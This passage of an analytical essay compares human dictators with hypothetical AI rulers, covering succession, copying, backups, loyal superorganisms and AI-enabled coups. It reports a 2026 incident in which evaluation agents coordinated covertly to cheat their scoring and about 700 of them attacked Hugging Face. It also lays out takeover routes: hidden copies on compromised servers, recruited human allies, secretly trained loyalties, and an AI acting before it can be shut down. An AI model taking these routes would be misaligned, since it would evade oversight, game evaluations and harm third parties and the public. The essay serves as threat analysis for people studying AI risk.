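| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
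| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so he counts Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Coups are still the most common kind of exit when he leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year. But about a third of all the dictators in his data left office constitutionally or died naturally, so insiders removed somewhat less than half of the total.

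The danger from insiders shrinks if a ruler survives long enough to get rid of them. Svolik argues that the only real way a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power is to rebel. If a rebellion failed, the rebels would probably die, so they may let a small grab for power pass. After several, they may be too weak to stop him. If dictators needed to get away with ten such steps and had a four-in-five chance each time, only about one in nine would succeed. This fits Svolik's view that personal autocracy is rare but keeps appearing in every kind of dictatorship.

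Milan Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Stalin began as the first kind and became the second, and he ruled until he died of a stroke. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a scholar of dictatorship says that personalist rulers may fall to a coup in their early years, but that after about 20 years in power they are most likely to die in office.

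### What a leader's death changes

The historian Thomas Carlyle thought that great men made history. Tolstoy thought that these so-called great men had almost no influence on it, in which case a ruler's death would hardly matter.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this with data on economic growth. Because a bad economy often causes an ordinary change of leader, they looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They had records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and 57 of the deaths were usable. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

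Growth varies a lot anyway, so they calculated how much it would normally differ between two such periods. The ratio of the actual variance to the normal one, *J*, should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. They found a *J* of 1.31. Let σ be the normal year-to-year variation in growth, which was 6 percentage points in these countries, and let *T* be the five years in each period. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

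θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*) = 6 × √(0.31/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year would make a country about 16% richer over ten years. For autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. The effects were particularly strong in autocracies without political parties or a legislature.

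After a leader's death, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because some countries did better and others did worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, but one such case could be a coincidence. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found few that were statistically significant. Leaders therefore seem to matter as a group, although it is hard to tell which ones were good for growth. Jones and Olken's result also suggests that parties and legislatures can stop one person from having much effect on a whole economy, and that this protection doesn't depend on the leader being mortal.

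For their next study, the working version of *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives and collected 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them someone fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries, so the researchers compared successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decided whether an attempt succeeded. In 1939, for example, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him.

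When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy over the next year or so than when the attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the rules. The country was still more likely to be a democracy ten years later, but most of that difference had faded by twenty years. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference. Jones and Olken reported the same pattern in the version of their study published in 2009.

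Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts can't show how much of the difference comes from the deaths and how much from the failures, which may provoke a crackdown. Further analysis, which Jones and Olken consider more speculative, suggests that the deaths account for most of it. But three-quarters of attempts fail, and the failures seem to make democracy slightly less likely. The effects on war were mixed: killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps shorten large ones. Assassination was also rare, and a given leader had less than a 0.3% chance of being killed this way in a given year.

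Natural deaths had much smaller effects on political systems. *When Dictators Die*, an essay by Kendall-Taylor and the political scientist Erica Frantz, argues that a dictator's death in office rarely gives a country the chance to change its regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, they studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012, and in 87% of cases the regime was still intact through the following year. After other kinds of exit, the figure was 43%. That gap is partly to be expected, because coups and civil wars are often attempts to bring down the regime, but the 87% figure still suggests that a dictator's death alone is unlikely to end a regime soon.

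### The succession problem

Islam Karimov ruled Uzbekistan for 25 years and died in 2016. According to Good Authority, a politics website, the constitution said that power should pass to the chairman of the Senate, but the country's elite gave it to the prime minister instead, with very little disruption. People with good jobs under the old ruler share an interest in keeping them, so they have a reason to agree quickly on a successor.

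A ruler faces danger whether or not he names an heir. If he names one, ambitious people start to gather around the heir, who has something to gain from the ruler's early death. If he names nobody, his allies have reason to fear a fight when he dies and may try to settle the succession before then. Illness makes this worse, because allies can't count on future rewards from a dying ruler. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) uses leaders' health to help estimate the risk of a coup or a revolution.

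Even a successful handover doesn't reproduce the ruler. Hafez al-Assad of Syria prepared his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in a car crash in 1994. Hafez then recalled his second son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing anyone who might challenge Bashar, who became president in 2000 and lost the country in 2024. Stalin's successors shot his police chief within a year of his death and denounced Stalin himself in 1956.

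These changes are one reason tyranny has not lasted indefinitely. In an article on "stable totalitarianism", the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that war, resistance and changes in values have brought down every totalitarian regime that has fallen. It suggests that a dictator might solve the succession problem by giving an AI control of the army and the surveillance system, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death. Digital error correction would keep those goals constant. The article puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation it describes as highly simplified. A hardware-bound AI would suit this plan badly, because error correction needs redundant copies of the information, and there would be no exact copy of what the device had learned. Its goals could drift as its hardware changed.

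### Would a hardware-bound AI need people?

A hardware-bound AI would depend on others at least as much as La Boétie's tyrant did, because it has no hands and needs someone to supply its electricity, keep it cool and replace its worn parts.

But Hume assumes that force comes from people, who can change their minds. If the AI could direct armed drones and robots that run ordinary software, it would not need to win them over. People would still have to build and maintain these machines until machines could do that too, and a hostile engineer might be able to take control of them. The guardianship dilemma would then be largely a problem of computer security. An AI's need for people depends more on how much machines can do than on whether the AI can copy itself.

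As long as people look after the device, its technicians can stop it, much as the Praetorian Guard could remove an emperor. Their job is easier because they can cut its power or its network connection without hurting anyone. If the device keeps what it has learned while it is off, they can also switch it off on mere suspicion, investigate, and switch it on again if they were wrong, which nobody can do to a president.

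The same feature could help the AI's supporters, who could switch the AI on again if they got hold of the device. Napoleon's enemies sent him to Elba in 1814 with his abilities intact, and within a year he was ruling from Paris again. To be safe, the people who removed a hardware-bound AI would have to guard the device permanently or destroy it, which they would only have to do once because there would be no backup.

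The device might be hard to reach. John F. Kennedy was riding in an open car when an assassin shot him, whereas a machine could stay in a bunker and monitor its cameras all night. A more serious obstacle is that people might not want to switch it off. If hospitals and tax offices relied on it, thousands of people would believe they benefited from keeping it running, which Hume called an opinion of interest, just as La Boétie's courtiers believed they benefited from keeping a tyrant in power.

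Being easy to destroy could also make an AI more dangerous, if it cared about its own survival. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders change political institutions in response to threats that have not yet materialised, and that they tighten their rule when the main threat comes from insiders. If an AI had no backup, destroying its device could end it, so it would have more reason to act before anyone tried.

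### Information and attention

People would lie to an AI they feared, just as they lie to human rulers. An AI could check some of what they told it. For example, satellite images would have shown that China's 1958 harvest was far below the official figure. Loyalty is harder to check. An AI could compare everything a general had written over ten years and notice a change of tone, but generals who knew this would write carefully and share their real opinions only where it couldn't hear them. Wintrobe's dilemma comes from the threat a ruler poses, so it would apply to any ruler that can punish people, including an AI.

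An AI on a fast device would also have more attention than a person. Someone who reads for ten hours a day at three minutes a page gets through 200 pages. An AI that read a thousand times as fast and never slept would get through 480,000 pages a day, or more than 28 about each of 16,807 employees. On a slow device, the AI would need secretaries and summaries, as a minister does.

### Ageing, death and heirs

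A hardware-bound AI could wear out, though it would not age as people do. Analog components drift, and this matters more if the device's abilities depend on the exact properties of its parts. Engineers could perhaps replace one small part at a time and let the rest of the system train the replacement, much as people sometimes recover a skill after a small stroke. Nobody has shown that this would work for a large system. If it did, the device might last as long as someone kept repairing it.

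How much difference that would make depends on the other dangers. A man in his late seventies has roughly a 5% chance of dying in a given year. If his annual risks of death and removal both stayed constant, his expected time in power, in years, would be about 1 divided by their sum.

| Risk of removal each year | Expected years in power with a 5% risk of death | Expected years in power with no risk of death |
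|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | 8 |
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 14 | 50 |
| 1% | 17 | 100 |

A ruler whose colleagues can still overthrow him would gain only a couple of years in power from not ageing, but an established autocrat, who has made himself nearly impossible to remove, could gain decades. For most of history, death has been the last protection against such autocrats. A hardware-bound AI that became that hard to remove and could repair itself would not die of old age, although a fire or flood could still destroy it.

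A hardware-bound AI would, by definition, have no identical heir. It could train a successor, perhaps more patiently than Hafez al-Assad trained his son Bashar, but the successor would have its own hardware and perhaps its own aims. An AI that understood this might be reluctant to build a more capable successor, just as a king might fear a talented crown prince. Its builders could make more devices of the same design, but these would be potential rivals rather than continuations of it.

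### Which safeguards depend on which limits

Term limits depend on people being willing to remove a leader who stays too long. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions such as parties and legislatures restrain a dictator only if his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In Russia, the constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term as president in 2008. He became prime minister, officials kept deferring to him, and he returned to the presidency in 2012.

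A law could limit a hardware-bound AI to five years in a role. To enforce it, people would have to switch the AI off or block its contact with the officials who relied on its advice. This would be disruptive because a replacement would have to learn the job separately, whereas a new president has usually had a long career in politics. A government could train two devices side by side and alternate between them, which would cost about twice as much but make the limit much easier to enforce.

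Divided command depends on a ruler needing other people who think for themselves. The United States requires more than one officer to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so a single officer who has gone mad can't do it. This would also restrain an AI that had to act through the officers, unless it was the trusted adviser of all of them. If the missiles took orders directly from the AI, the rule would not help unless engineers built a second key into the weapon and gave it to a person. Two hardware-bound AIs could also check each other, though they could still conspire, as generals do. Because they would have learned separately, they would be less likely to share blind spots than Claudius and Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model.

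Audits work partly because people who misuse power need accomplices. A corrupt minister needs a banker and probably a secretary, and either might keep records or talk. An AI that planned alone and moved the money itself would leave auditors with fewer witnesses. But if the AI ran on a single device, everything it sent or received would pass through a few connections, so auditors could record all of it, which they could never do with a minister. They would probably need another fast machine to read the recordings.

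Some people's only protection from a ruler has been that he would eventually die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years until he died of natural causes in 1975, and three years later the country had a democratic constitution. Waiting would not work against an AI whose hardware engineers could keep repairing, unless its builders had included a part that wears out on a known date and that neither the AI nor its supporters could replace.

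## What copying adds: identical subordinates, instant scale and survival

Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years with an army and a police force, but every minister he appointed had his own ambitions and his own idea of what Franco wanted. If Franco had been software, he could have staffed the ministries with copies of himself.

Writers on digital minds explored this possibility long before any AI could do office work. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considered emulations, software models that behave like a particular human brain. Nobody has built one, but a talk he gave in Oxford that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to intelligent programs in general. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed the advantages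 that any mind running on a computer would have over a human one. Both writers had ties to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but many of the gains they describe would also appeal to an ordinary employer.

### Subordinates who share the leader's aims

Shulman's central idea is the superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are each willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. An organisation could build one by saving the state of a single emulation and making test copies. It would use psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the copies' software until it clearly understood their loyalties. Then it could make as many copies of the saved state as it needed.

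The copies would change as they had different experiences. Shulman's solution is to delete each one after a short time and start a fresh one from the saved state. A police copy that began to have doubts would soon be deleted, and its replacement would not remember them. Members of a superorganism would accept this, whereas self-interested people would try to escape. Repeated billions of times, the method could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with perhaps one copy for every other resident. Shulman notes that a government could use such a force to uphold a liberal constitution or to run a permanent tyranny.

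No human ruler has been able to test subordinates as thoroughly as the owner of an AI's saved state could. Stalin could replace a provincial secretary with someone who seemed more reliable, but the newcomer also had private opinions and good reasons to hide them. The owner of a saved state could run copies of it through a thousand fake plots, and because each copy would start fresh, none would learn to expect the next plot. The tests fail if the copies can tell a staged plot from a real one, and current AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

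Copies should also understand each other better. Sotala traces many misunderstandings to people attaching different concepts to the same word, which copies would do less. In Williamson's model, a leader with five levels below him gets the work of 1,300 people if each subordinate carries out 60% of what his superior intends, and the work of 15,200 if each carries out 98%. But copies that all misread a drawing in the same way could still distort it as they passed it on, as people did in Bartlett's experiment, where a drawing of an owl became a cat.

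In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described another problem with large groups. Each member benefits from the group's success whether or not he helps, so a selfish member leaves the work to others. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds with no self-interest, particularly if many copies existed and losing one hardly mattered to the overall purpose. An employer of such minds would not need to pay commissions, and might not need many auditors.

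### Whether copies would stay loyal

Copies of a leader make good subordinates only if they want something that all of them can work for at once, such as victory for their country. If a tyrant wants to be in charge himself, each copy of him will want to be in charge too, and will know exactly how he treats rivals. King Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed completely, since they both wanted Milan. Copies of an ambitious leader could become rivals in the same way, by wanting the same thing. Most human leaders want both personal power and the success of a shared cause.

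Shulman's answer is to copy people whose views already make deletion acceptable to them. Some people, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, want someone with their memories and character to carry on, and don't much mind in which body. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that he dies. A soldier ready to die for her country might be ready to do so many times over if other copies could take up her projects. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other. If A creates B and C and values them equally, A does best when each of them values the other as much as itself.

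Competition would then make the loyal groups more common. Employers would keep making copies until the wage for an emulation's work barely covered the cost of its hardware, and a modest advantage in productivity would then let one group price the others out of the market. This argument is about which groups would win in the long run, so it is little help in predicting whether the first thousand copies of any particular mind would be loyal. The survey of philosophers doesn't help much either, since people can accept a thought experiment far more easily than they can accept being deleted.

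Sotala is more doubtful about emulated humans. He says they might cooperate no better than people do now. In that case, being easy to copy could be a disadvantage, because they would drive down each other's wages. An AI that spawned copies of itself might do better.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote a long reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. It presents Shulman's paper as an extra argument for the view that a single powerful mind with well-integrated values will soon rule the world, which Hanson had disputed in an earlier debate. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter doubted that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from its other parts. If the commenter is right, a superorganism must choose between experienced officials and reliable ones, because resetting a copy to protect its values also erases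 what it has learned on the job. The commenter also thought that a large organism could tolerate some rebels if they were few or weak, so the copies might not need to be perfectly loyal.

Identical subordinates also change the kind of betrayal a ruler has to fear. Suppose he has seven generals, and each has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one is a traitor, but only about a 0.3% chance that most of them are. If the generals are seven copies of one mind, they are probably all loyal or all disloyal, so both chances are about 10%. He is much less likely to have a traitor among them, but much more likely to lose the whole army at once. Human officers' loyalties are not independent either, as Spain's commanders showed in 1981. One big advantage of copies is that thoroughly testing one tells the ruler a great deal about the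 other six. But an enemy who found an argument that won over one would probably win over the rest too.

### Seven hundred agents

The best evidence about how real instances treat each other comes from an accident during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Each AI agent, an instance that acts on a computer by itself, was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

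Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that completely separate agents had formed large teams. She had expected to find that a few agents had got out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared research and tools, asked each other for help and divided large problems into small ones.

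A loose hierarchy appeared within days. One agent, which had a larger budget than the agent that had started the board, issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of the 30 agents the investigators examined closely, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. No single agent directed the whole group, though, since about 90% of the assignments came from other agents.

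Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for what they called the "collective", which sounds a lot like Shulman's superorganism. They gave up fairly little, however, because many thought their assigned tasks were impossible and already expected to fail. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation scored them. They all faced the same examiner, so helping each other served each agent's own purpose. Nobody knows whether they would still have helped each other if only one of them could have passed.

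Most of the activity came from instances of a single internal model, but the investigators attributed roughly 5% to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agents did not have to be identical to cooperate. Having the same weights also did not make them all act the same way, since about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that the group of agents pursued goals its members could not have achieved individually. This is the clearest benefit of having many instances. A human organiser who wanted 700 skilled helpers within a week would need a lot of money or an existing army. The agents needed neither, because OpenAI had already started all the runs for its evaluation and they only had to find each other.

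### A workforce made in minutes

A human takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become a productive worker. Sotala cites an estimate that raising an American child for 18 years cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind takes very little time and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-leading the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calculated in 2022 how large such a workforce could be. His blog post, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training a model requires far more computing than running it. He assumed that somebody would train the first AI able to do any remote job around 2036, using about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy at human speed would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

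10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Its owner could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That was over 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

These were rough guesses from before ChatGPT existed, based on a report by Cotra that estimated AI's needs partly from the human brain. The number of copies depends directly on how much computing each one needs. If each needed 100 times as much, the same machines could run only about three million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since described fewer but faster workers. He expects that the resources used to train a very capable future model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed,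 and that this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. A million instances at those speeds would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people at normal speed, so the two estimates are closer than the numbers of copies suggest.

The owner could also expand the workforce by spending what the copies earn on hardware for more copies. *Digital Minds* quotes Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who write that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially until other constraints stop it. If each copy earned enough every three months to pay for another, a thousand copies would become a million in two and a half years. In practice, each copy's earnings would fall as more copies competed for the same work, and chips and electricity would run short.

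Adding copies helps less when part of the work has to wait for something else. A formula that Sotala takes from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, puts a number on this. If a share *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest cannot, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can be divided among copies (*f* = 0.9), a thousand copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one, and even a million finish it less than ten times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, with human code review as the new bottleneck. Anthropic nevertheless describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

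A leader could already get that much labour by hiring, or by taking over an institution. Copying removes the wait and much of the need for other people's consent. Sotala also answers Bach, another writer on AI, who argues that organisations such as companies and governments are already more powerful than individuals, so AI would only make them somewhat stronger. Sotala replies that organisations can do more by adding people but cannot think faster, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them hijack their goals. The East India Company's directors faced this last problem.

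### Surviving the loss of a body

The Munich beer hall bomb could have killed Hitler, but a copyable AI destroyed in a similar attack could be restarted from a file stored elsewhere, losing only what it had learned since it saved the file.

An AI with many hidden copies can survive even if people are likely to find each one. Suppose people find and destroy each copy with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. There is then an 88% chance that at least one of 20 copies survives, and a 99% chance with 44 copies. These figures overstate the AI's chances, because people who find one copy will know better where to look for others, and a large model needs computers that can run it.

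Sotala estimated that a mind as good at hacking as the best malware writers could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers. He assumed that it could capture about 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of 2012, and that each copy would need 10¹³ operations a second. Using Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ reduces the number to 1,200 copies, which is still more than enough to survive a search.

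Karnofsky thinks hidden files would not be enough for AIs that wanted power. Once people understood the danger, they could attack or shut down the few places with most of the servers. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment, and the easiest way to get one might be to have human allies buy it. So backups would preserve the AI's mind, but it would still have to persuade or pay people to get its power back.

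When James II of England fled to France in 1688, he kept his claim to the throne and a small court. His supporters rebelled in 1715 and 1745 on behalf of his son and lost both times. A restored backup of a deposed AI would be in much the same position. It would still have its plans and abilities, but someone else would hold its office. It could wait longer than the Stuarts for a chance to return because it would not depend on heirs.

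Backups may also make threats less effective. Shulman imagines a nuclear war between a country of superorganisms and a country of ordinary self-interested minds. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side completely but loses 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation. The self-interested minds would be very reluctant to attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms would regard the loss as no worse than the routine deletion of copies, and would replace the dead as they built new hardware. The example leaves out third countries, which might take advantage of a rival that had just lost most of its population. But a ruler who doesn't mind such losses would be very hard to deter.

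### Learning once for everyone

The East India Company's college had to teach every class of administrators from the beginning. If a skill takes a year to learn, 16,807 people need 16,807 years of study in total, whereas a digital mind could learn it once and share it. Sotala thinks this could work for separate skills as well as whole minds, if a skill can be packaged as a module.

Shulman also suggests that an organisation could teach thousands or millions of copies of the same emulation by different methods, test them all, and make the best one the starting point for the next generation. It could also save an emulation at its most alert and start each short job with a new copy from that moment. He thinks this might multiply the emulation's output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Both methods involve deleting enormous numbers of copies, so only a superorganism would cooperate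 willingly.

Copying would make a ruler's police better at their work. When one officer saw through a trick that dissidents used to avoid surveillance, every officer could know it the same day, while the dissidents would have to warn each other one by one. But a mistaken lesson would spread just as fast, and the whole force would then make the same mistake.

Of the gains from copying, pooled learning is the one a group of hardware-bound AIs could imitate best. The agents in July shared their discoveries in written messages, without exchanging weights, and people have done the same with manuals for centuries. Sotala warns that transferring skills directly depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Hinton's averaging method avoids this problem for identical copies, because nobody needs to know where in the network a skill is.

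### A ruler who needs nobody

La Boétie's tyrant relied on people who could stop obeying him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Soldiers, officials and specialists have stopped many attempts to seize power by refusing to help. AI workers that could do their jobs would not have to be consulted in the same way, so a very small group could take and hold power. Filan's 2025 interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, accordingly begins with how to stage a coup without AI.

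Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and if that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. A few people could also reserve for themselves the AI systems best at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

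Copying makes it much easier to build a loyal force in secret. A plotter who wanted 10,000 officers on his side would have to approach many of them, and any of them might report him. If each person in a plot has a 1% chance of giving it away, a plot of 100 people has a 63% chance of discovery, and a plot of five has about a 5% chance. Corrupting one training run might take only a few people, and every copy of the model would then have the same loyalty. With hardware-bound AI, the plotter would have to train each machine separately, and some would probably not turn out as he intended.

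The argument has some weak points. Software can plan, spy and run a tax office, but it can't arrest anyone. A ruler who wanted to replace his police would need many robots, and factories can't build them in minutes. The people building them would have time to notice what they were for, and could refuse. Ministries, companies and foreign governments would also have their own AI. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power won't help if AI systems everywhere coordinate against humans, but his argument doesn't apply when each system faithfully serves a different owner.

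A commenter under the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* also argued that a plotter without human helpers has to trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily use people to keep control of it. An AI with its own aims could then take over the country. This risk makes the plan less attractive to the plotter, but it should not reassure anyone else.

Copying could also help prevent such a coup. If a company trains a model to refuse to help seize power unlawfully, every copy will tend to refuse, whereas a human army has to teach each recruit to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers build such refusals into their models and have outsiders check for hidden loyalties. However, a plotter who got hold of the weights could try to train the refusal out.

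### One mind in command of many copies

People can't copy themselves, but they already direct AI systems that run as many copies. Someone with an account and a credit card can put several instances to work today. A hardware-bound AI could do the same if it could send messages and pay for things.

The number of instances it could direct would depend on how much of its attention each one took. If a person needs a minute to set and check a task that keeps an agent busy for four hours, that person can keep 240 agents working. If the checking takes half an hour, as a careful code review easily might, the number falls to eight, but a device a hundred times as fast as a person could still supervise 800. It could also appoint coordinators, and the July incident suggests that some instances would take on that role with little encouragement.

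This gap also opens up a path that Karnofsky described for a single copyable AI in a world with few AI systems and many idle computers. Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and earns money, and the allies then rent computers for more copies. The operation might look from outside like a small investment firm. A hardware-bound AI couldn't copy itself onto those computers, but it could run ordinary AI on them.

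Its workforce would not share its aims, at least at the start. Another company would have trained the model, including to refuse certain requests, and could close the account if it noticed something wrong. In that respect the copies would be like Francesco Sforza's soldiers, who were useful to Milan only as long as he was. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be more dependable, because the developer can't take them back and the new owner can retrain them.

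A hardware-bound AI could come close to copying itself by training an ordinary model to imitate it. It could produce a great many examples of how it would answer questions and make decisions, and a model trained on them would learn some of what the device knew. Anyone could then copy that model. Hinton expects much of the knowledge to be lost in such teaching, but a subordinate doesn't have to match its leader in everything, and a fast device could produce far more lessons than a human teacher could.

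If people then destroyed the device, the copies would remain. They might keep following its last instructions, as an army can finish a campaign after its general dies, or they might fight each other, as Alexander the Great's generals did. Binding one AI to its hardware therefore removes much less danger if that AI can use capable AI that can be copied than if every capable AI is bound too.

The table sets out how much copying matters for each route to power, for a leader who is a single mind.

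| Route to power | Is copying needed, helpful or irrelevant? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Helpful | Followers can spread a message without the leader. Copies add most when the message doesn't spread by itself or the device is slow. |
| Hiring | Mostly irrelevant | A given sum buys the same work for one instance as for a thousand. Extra instances could earn the money faster. |
| Delegation | Helpful | Copies could lose less of the leader's intentions at each level, but a leader with seven human subordinates can already direct thousands. |
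| Taking office | Irrelevant | An office has one holder, and the staff, files and habit of obedience come with it. |
| Alliance and conquest | Helpful | Being useful to one side in a conflict takes only one mind. Copies could replace losses and hold allies to their promises, as new shiploads of Spaniards did for Cortés. |
| Replacing human labour | Needed in practice | Separately taught machines would be slow and costly to prepare. The copies can be of any capable AI, so a leader that cannot be copied could use them too. |
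| Surviving removal | Helpful, and needed once the body is destroyed | Careful rulers have kept power for decades without a copy. Only a copy lets the same mind return after the loss of its hardware, and it would still have to win back its office. |

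## How far the human record carries over to AI

Most of the evidence about how people gain power comes from those who succeeded. Historians write about Stalin because he won, and much less about the party secretaries who had similar ambitions but failed. The implications of Stalin's career for an AI that cannot be copied depend partly on how unusual that career was.

### The odds of gaining power

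Svolik's data imply that about 500 dictators held power between 1946 and 2008. Nearly ten billion people were alive at some point in those years, so about one person in 20 million was a dictator. The rate for all of history may be similar. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If 10,000 of them held dangerous power, which is only a guess, the rate is about one in 12 million.

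These odds are so low partly because there are very few positions at the top. A country of 100 million people can have only one dictator, no matter how many of them want to be one. People who start nearer the top have much better odds.

| Starting point | Contenders | Odds of becoming dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive between 1946 and 2008 | Nearly 10 billion people | 1 in 20 million |
| Radical nationalist groups in Germany in 1920 | About 70 groups, by the historian Ian Kershaw's count | 1 in 70 |
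| Full members of the Soviet Politburo in April 1922, apart from Lenin | 6 people | 1 in 6 |

The German and Soviet rows make the odds look better than they were, since both countries did end up with a dictator. Plenty of other countries had extremist groups in 1920 that never took power. The type of government also matters, and Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Even so, the odds vary enormously with the starting point, and an AI that already advised a government would start much closer to power than an ordinary member of the public.

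Rarity is also less reassuring if there are many AIs. If each of *N* AIs independently has a probability *p* of gaining dangerous power, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is one in 20 million, the chance that at least one AI succeeds would be 5% with a million AIs and 63% with 20 million. If each AI were a thousand times more likely to succeed than an average person, 20,000 AIs would be enough for a 63% chance.

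Hardware-bound AIs that each learned separately would fit the independence assumption better than copies would. But they would also obstruct each other, so *p* should fall as *N* rises. Something like this happened with people. The world's population more than doubled between 1946 and 2008, but there were fewer dictatorships in 2008 than in the late 1970s.

Human dictators had to want to rule, and most people don't. Training might produce AIs that seek power much more often than people do, or hardly ever, and we can't tell which from the number of human dictators.

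### Why nobody has ruled the world

Even the most successful rulers fell far short of ruling everyone. These figures are rounded from the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| State or empire | Year | People | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| China under the Qing dynasty | 1820 | 381 million | 37% |
| British Empire | 1913 | 412 million | 23% |
| China under Mao | 1976 | 930 million | 22% |
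| Soviet Union under Stalin | 1950 | 180 million | 7% |

The Persian Empire's share of the world's people in about 480 BC, which some lists put at 44%, is uncertain because nobody counted them and modern estimates of the empire's population differ by a factor of two or more. Economic power is divided today. According to Hadshar, no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%.

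Being impossible to copy explains little of this limit. If each superior directed seven people, a hierarchy that included all 1.4 billion people in China would need eleven levels below the leader, and one that included all eight billion people on Earth would need twelve. In Williamson's model, someone who could run China through subordinates could run the world by adding one level.

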